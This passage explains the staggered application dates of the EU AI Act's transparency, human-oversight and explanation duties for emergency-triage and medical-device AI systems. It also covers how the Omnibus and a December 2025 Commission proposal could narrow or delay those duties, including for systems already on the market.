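| Duty | Systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | Annex III uses, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
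| Transparency and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | Medical devices that need a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Explanation of individual decisions (Article 86) | Annex III uses only, with some exceptions | 2 August 2026 |

The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not Article 86, so it is unclear how much anyone can use that article's right before December 2027.

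The EU could narrow the AI Act's duties for medical devices before they take effect. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit the Act's requirements because product law already gives equivalent protection. It can limit Articles 13 and 14, among others. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would also revise the medical device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws.

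Systems already on the market will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. A developer that launches an antibiotic assistant before August 2028 could therefore avoid the new duties for some time. How long may depend on whether replacing its language model counts as a significant change.
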